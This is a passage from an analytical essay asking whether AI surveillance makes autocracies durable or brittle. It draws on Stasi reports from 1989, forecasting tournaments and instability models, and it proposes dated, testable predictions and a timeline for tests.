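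Most of these reports were accurate about the opposition. The Stasi had informers in all the main groups, and in May it correctly told the leadership that the opposition was still fairly small. From September it reported the protest movement's rapid growth, sometimes several times a day. Münkel concludes that poor information does not explain the leaders' failure to respond.

However, her evidence is partly compatible with the brittle camp's view. The Stasi's frankest explanations of the discontent, such as shortages, travel restrictions and the ruling party's own failures, appeared mainly in its reports on the public mood, which usually went only to its own chiefs. The reports for politicians more often blamed Western influence. One of the mood reports, *Hinweise auf Reaktionen progressiver Kräfte zur innenpolitischen Lage in der DDR* (1989), warned on 8 October that even the regime's supporters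 were turning away from its leaders. Two days later the Stasi wrote a long account of the mass demonstrations in Leipzig, Dresden and Magdeburg for members of the Politburo, the party's top committee, but the head of the reporting unit sent it only to colleagues inside the Stasi. The leaders thus heard a lot about who was protesting and where, but less about the reasons.

Honecker also appears to have understood the threat and felt unable to act. *Die DDR zuletzt* (Staadt) recounts that in January 1989 he told a Soviet diplomat that only repression could stop independent human rights groups, and that prosecuting their members would bring massive hostile campaigns from NATO and West Germany. *Staatssicherheit und Wirtschaftskrise* (Malycha 2014) describes Stasi warnings about economic decline during the 1980s. *The Fall of the Wall* (Hertle 2001) reports that by 1989 the economy was close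 to ruin and the Soviet empire had been declining for at least a decade. Better reports could not have provided money or Soviet military support.

A ruler's files might reveal any of these failures:

| What went wrong | What the files would contain | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler did not know | Reassuring reports to him, and angrier ones lower down | Supports the brittle view, if AI produced or hid behind the reassurance |
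| He was told but did not believe it | Accurate warnings, and minutes in which he dismisses them | Better data would not have helped |
| He knew but could not act | Accurate warnings, then arguments about missing money, troops or allies | Counts against the claim that good information keeps regimes in power |

East Germany had some of each, but the last two fit best. In the summer of 1989 its leaders still believed their country was an island of stability, despite months of warnings, according to the Stasi-Mediathek (1989), an online archive of Stasi records. The case fits neither camp's view neatly, because the regime had one of the most thorough surveillance systems in history and was not especially ignorant, yet it still fell.

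Files like these can take decades to appear. Two historians published a selection of the 1989 reports within months, but the full set for that year came out only in 2019. East Germany's files opened because the state disappeared, whereas most autocracies that fall are replaced by another autocracy, which has little reason to publish its predecessor's secrets.

Archives also come mostly from regimes that fell. Even if historians found misinformed rulers in every one, they could not conclude that misinformation brings regimes down, because rulers who survived might have been just as badly informed. To judge the role of AI, historians would also need to know which version of the software a government used, what data went into it, what it produced and who read the result. If only a summary survived, they could not tell whether the software missed the public's anger or the public never expressed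 it.

### Ways to explain away a result

Vague predictions are hard to refute. Waging Nonviolence (2016) gives the example of a columnist who said Italy might default, which would have been true whether or not it did. In the dispute about AI, there are more specific ways to avoid being refuted.

If a regime that heavily surveils its population falls, people who think AI makes autocracies durable can say that its AI was not yet good enough. If it survives, those who think AI makes autocracies brittle can say that it did not rely on AI enough. Either explanation might be correct, so researchers need to decide before a crisis which regimes count as relying on AI, and on which tools.

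People who expect AI to make autocracies brittle can also say that the collapse has not come yet. In 1969 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay called *Will the Soviet Union Survive until 1984?* It lasted until 1991, so some readers will call Amalrik a prophet and others will say he was wrong. A prediction of collapse can't be proved wrong if it has no deadline, but it can be tested if it gives both a deadline and a probability. If a forecast correctly gives each of ten regimes an independent 30 percent chance of falling within ten years, the chance that all ten survive is less than 3 percent.

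Calling a regime brittle only after it has fallen makes the theory true by definition. Suppose five of twenty autocracies fall and analysts then label those five brittle. The labels match the outcomes perfectly, but only because the analysts already knew which regimes had fallen. If they had instead rated ten of the twenty as brittle in advance, and three of those fell along with two of the others, we could see that their ratings were hardly better than chance.

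### AI changes faster than regimes fall

The excuse that the technology was not good enough is more plausible for AI than for most technologies, because AI can improve faster than experts expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6 percent.

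An old result should therefore count for less when the tools change. On the invented figures used earlier, one collapse in a crisis favours brittleness by a ratio of 6. Suppose the next generation of AI has only an even chance of affecting regimes in the same way, and that otherwise the old case is no evidence about the new tools. The ratio then drops to about 2.1, and an observer who began with even odds ends up 68 percent confident in brittleness instead of 86 percent.

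Measurements of how accurately software recognises faces or removes posts may be out of date within a year or two. Findings about whether officials lie to their superiors, or soldiers refuse to fire, should last longer because they depend much less on the software. Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that better software would not fix bad data is a prediction about future AI. It is wrong if each new generation of software does just as well in heavily censored countries as in open ones.

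### What opponents can agree on beforehand

Dated forecasts already exist for related events. *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger, 2017) describes six-month forecasts of coups, rebellions and protests that topple leaders, produced regularly since 2014 for most countries. Governments also run forecasting programmes, such as Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026). Since a public warning may lead a ruler to prevent the predicted event, forecasters could deposit sealed forecasts and publish them later.

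Definitions need as much care as dates. *Between 1 October 2018 and 30 September 2019, will an armed group* (2018), a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, asked whether an armed group would systematically kill 1,000 or more civilians in Mali during that period. It also named the organisation that would decide the answer. An earlier question, *Will there be a new episode of mass killing in Mali* (2016), mentioned a statistical ranking of the risk of killing by states, but killing by other groups would also have counted as a yes. The site's forecasts therefore could not have been compared fairly with that ranking.

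Researchers can also register an analysis, which means publishing exactly how they will analyse the data before they see the results. Otherwise, they can try several reasonable methods and report only the most striking result. If AI has no effect and a team tries ten independent methods, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the team has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one. The estimates of how digital repression affects collapse varied with the method, so a researcher could have reported only the most striking estimate.

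In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree on what each result would mean. After its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute organised one on whether AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation by 2100. It included 11 people who were worried about this and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds the most. Most of these questions would be settled by 2030.

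They hardly converged. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. Resolving one of the best cruxes they found would close, on average, only about 5 percent of the gap. They disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030 and how quickly the world usually changes. The exercise showed both groups that no result in the next few years was likely to settle the dispute.

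The same arithmetic works for autocracies. Suppose two people are 80 and 20 percent confident that AI makes them brittle. If both accept the invented crisis figures, a collapse would raise their confidence to 96 and 60 percent, and a survival would lower it to 64 and 10. A single crisis would narrow the 60-point gap between them by about 12 points on average. But at a crisis rate of 4 to 10 percent a year, any one regime has only an 18 to 41 percent chance of a crisis within five years. The expected narrowing over that time is therefore 2 to 5 points, though watching thirty regimes would narrow the gap far more.

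Accurate early forecasts should not earn either camp too much trust on the larger question. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and it found no link between people's accuracy on these and their views about long-term risks. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so each camp should enter a team.

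### How well do outsiders forecast instability?

The best-known statistical model came from a research group that the CIA funded. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, gives two-year forecasts of civil wars, genocides, collapses of state authority and turns away from democracy. More complex models did no better than this one, which used only four facts about a country: its type of regime, its infant mortality, whether at least four neighbours had major conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against minorities.

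"A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability" tested its model on each year from 1995 to 2004, using only information from earlier years. Of the 21 countries where instability broke out, the model had placed 18 in the riskiest fifth.

| | Instability followed | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| In the riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 |
| Not in the riskiest fifth | 3 | 992 |

Only 7 percent of the warnings were right, but a country with a warning was about 24 times as likely to become unstable as one without. Such warnings are useful for deciding which countries to watch, but not for predicting that a particular government will fall.

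The model is less useful for the dispute about AI. It did not count peaceful transitions to democracy, including several in Eastern Europe around 1989, so it was not designed to predict them. Its accuracy also declined. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that it performed best in the same decade Goldstone and colleagues used for their test, and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline, and models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had similar problems. If the causes of instability can change that much without AI, a model trained on older autocracies may be a poor baseline for judging newer ones.

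Forecasts of rarer or newer events do worse still. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) scored earlier five-year forecasts of genocide and political mass killing and found that the forecasts had identified between a third and a half of the cases. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a contest in forecasting war deaths, included a benchmark that assumed the latest month's violence would continue. From 2018 to 2020, this benchmark beat a forecast of no deaths anywhere, but it did worse from 2021 to 2023, when new wars began.

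Statistical models still compare well with experts. USIP (2008), an institute funded by the US Congress, reported that governments had turned to models because experts failed to predict major events. Ulfelder (2011), in *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, expected models to give more accurate warnings of mass killing than expert judgement, though never as sharp as governments would like. Bueno de Mesquita, in *Judging Judgment*, makes a stronger claim for certain models, citing hundreds of forecasts made in real time. But according to slides from Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy, superforecasters are about as accurate as the US government's instability models. Models therefore seem to outperform only ordinary experts, and practice may close much of that gap. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* found that experts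 who had taken part in its surveys only once or twice were the most pessimistic and the least accurate.

### Three sample predictions

People who think AI makes autocracies brittle could publicly endorse each of these predictions, and people who think it makes them durable could bet against it. The thresholds are suggestions, and the two sides should negotiate them.

1. **By 31 December 2027, censorship software built on a language model from 2026 will prove at least 5 percentage points less accurate during a political crisis than in the three months before it.** Both camps choose the model, the crisis and the posts before the test. Accuracy is the share of posts on which the software agrees with human coders, who do not see the dates. If nobody has run the test by the deadline, the prediction lapses.

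2. **In 2028 and 2029, AI forecasts will improve on the historical average by at least a quarter less in the 30 most censored countries than in 30 less censored countries with similar incomes.** Improvement means the percentage reduction in the Brier score. V-Dem's censorship ratings for 2026 determine the groups. The questions cover only events that censors cannot hide, such as a devaluation of more than 10 percent or a new head of government, and each group needs at least 500. An independent forecasting organisation publishes the result by 31 March 2030.

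3. **Of the first eight crises to begin after 1 January 2028 in the thirty autocracies that rely most on AI surveillance, at least four will end in collapse within a year.** A panel that both camps appoint lists the thirty by the end of 2027, using evidence of systems in use, not just purchases. A crisis is an attempted coup, or protests on the same day in at least five cities that demand the removal of the leader or regime. Collapse follows the rules of Geddes and colleagues, but leaves out foreign invasions. The panel decides by 31 December 2037, and the prediction lapses if fewer than eight crises have begun by the end of 2036.

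On the invented figures, the third prediction has an 83 percent chance of coming true if AI makes regimes brittle, 5 percent if it makes no difference and 0.5 percent if it makes them durable. The prediction coming true would therefore strongly favour brittleness. If it failed, that would count against brittleness but would hardly help to distinguish durability from no effect.

### When each test could give an answer

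The table leaves out the yearly risk of collapse, because even a halving of it would take decades to detect.

| When | Test | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Retest censorship software on posts from past crises | Whether newer models still fail when people start to speak openly |
| Now | Repeat the comparison of police AI and local protest with data from after 2020 | Whether newer tools reduce protest more than older ones |
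| Within about five years | Repeat direct questions and list experiments as cities install surveillance | Whether hidden discontent grows |
| Within about five years | Compare AI forecasts for censored and open countries | Whether censorship makes AI forecasts worse |
| Within about five years | Compare how quickly governments correct different kinds of policy mistake | Whether AI helps only with problems that sensors can measure |
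| Within about five years | Follow newly promoted generals | Whether a ruler keeps purging his own choices |
| Only in a crisis | Record how often heavily surveilled regimes fall, and how | Whether they are durable or brittle under pressure |
| Only in a crisis | Compare cities with working AI and cities still waiting for it | Whether AI helps the authorities keep control |
| Only when archives open | Compare the software's warnings with what the ruler read and decided | Whether he did not know, did not believe it or could not act |
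| Only when archives open | Check the evidence against purged officers | Whether the ruler found real plots or imagined them |
| Only when archives open | Look for plots and protests that AI helped to stop early | Whether it prevents the crises that would have toppled the regime |
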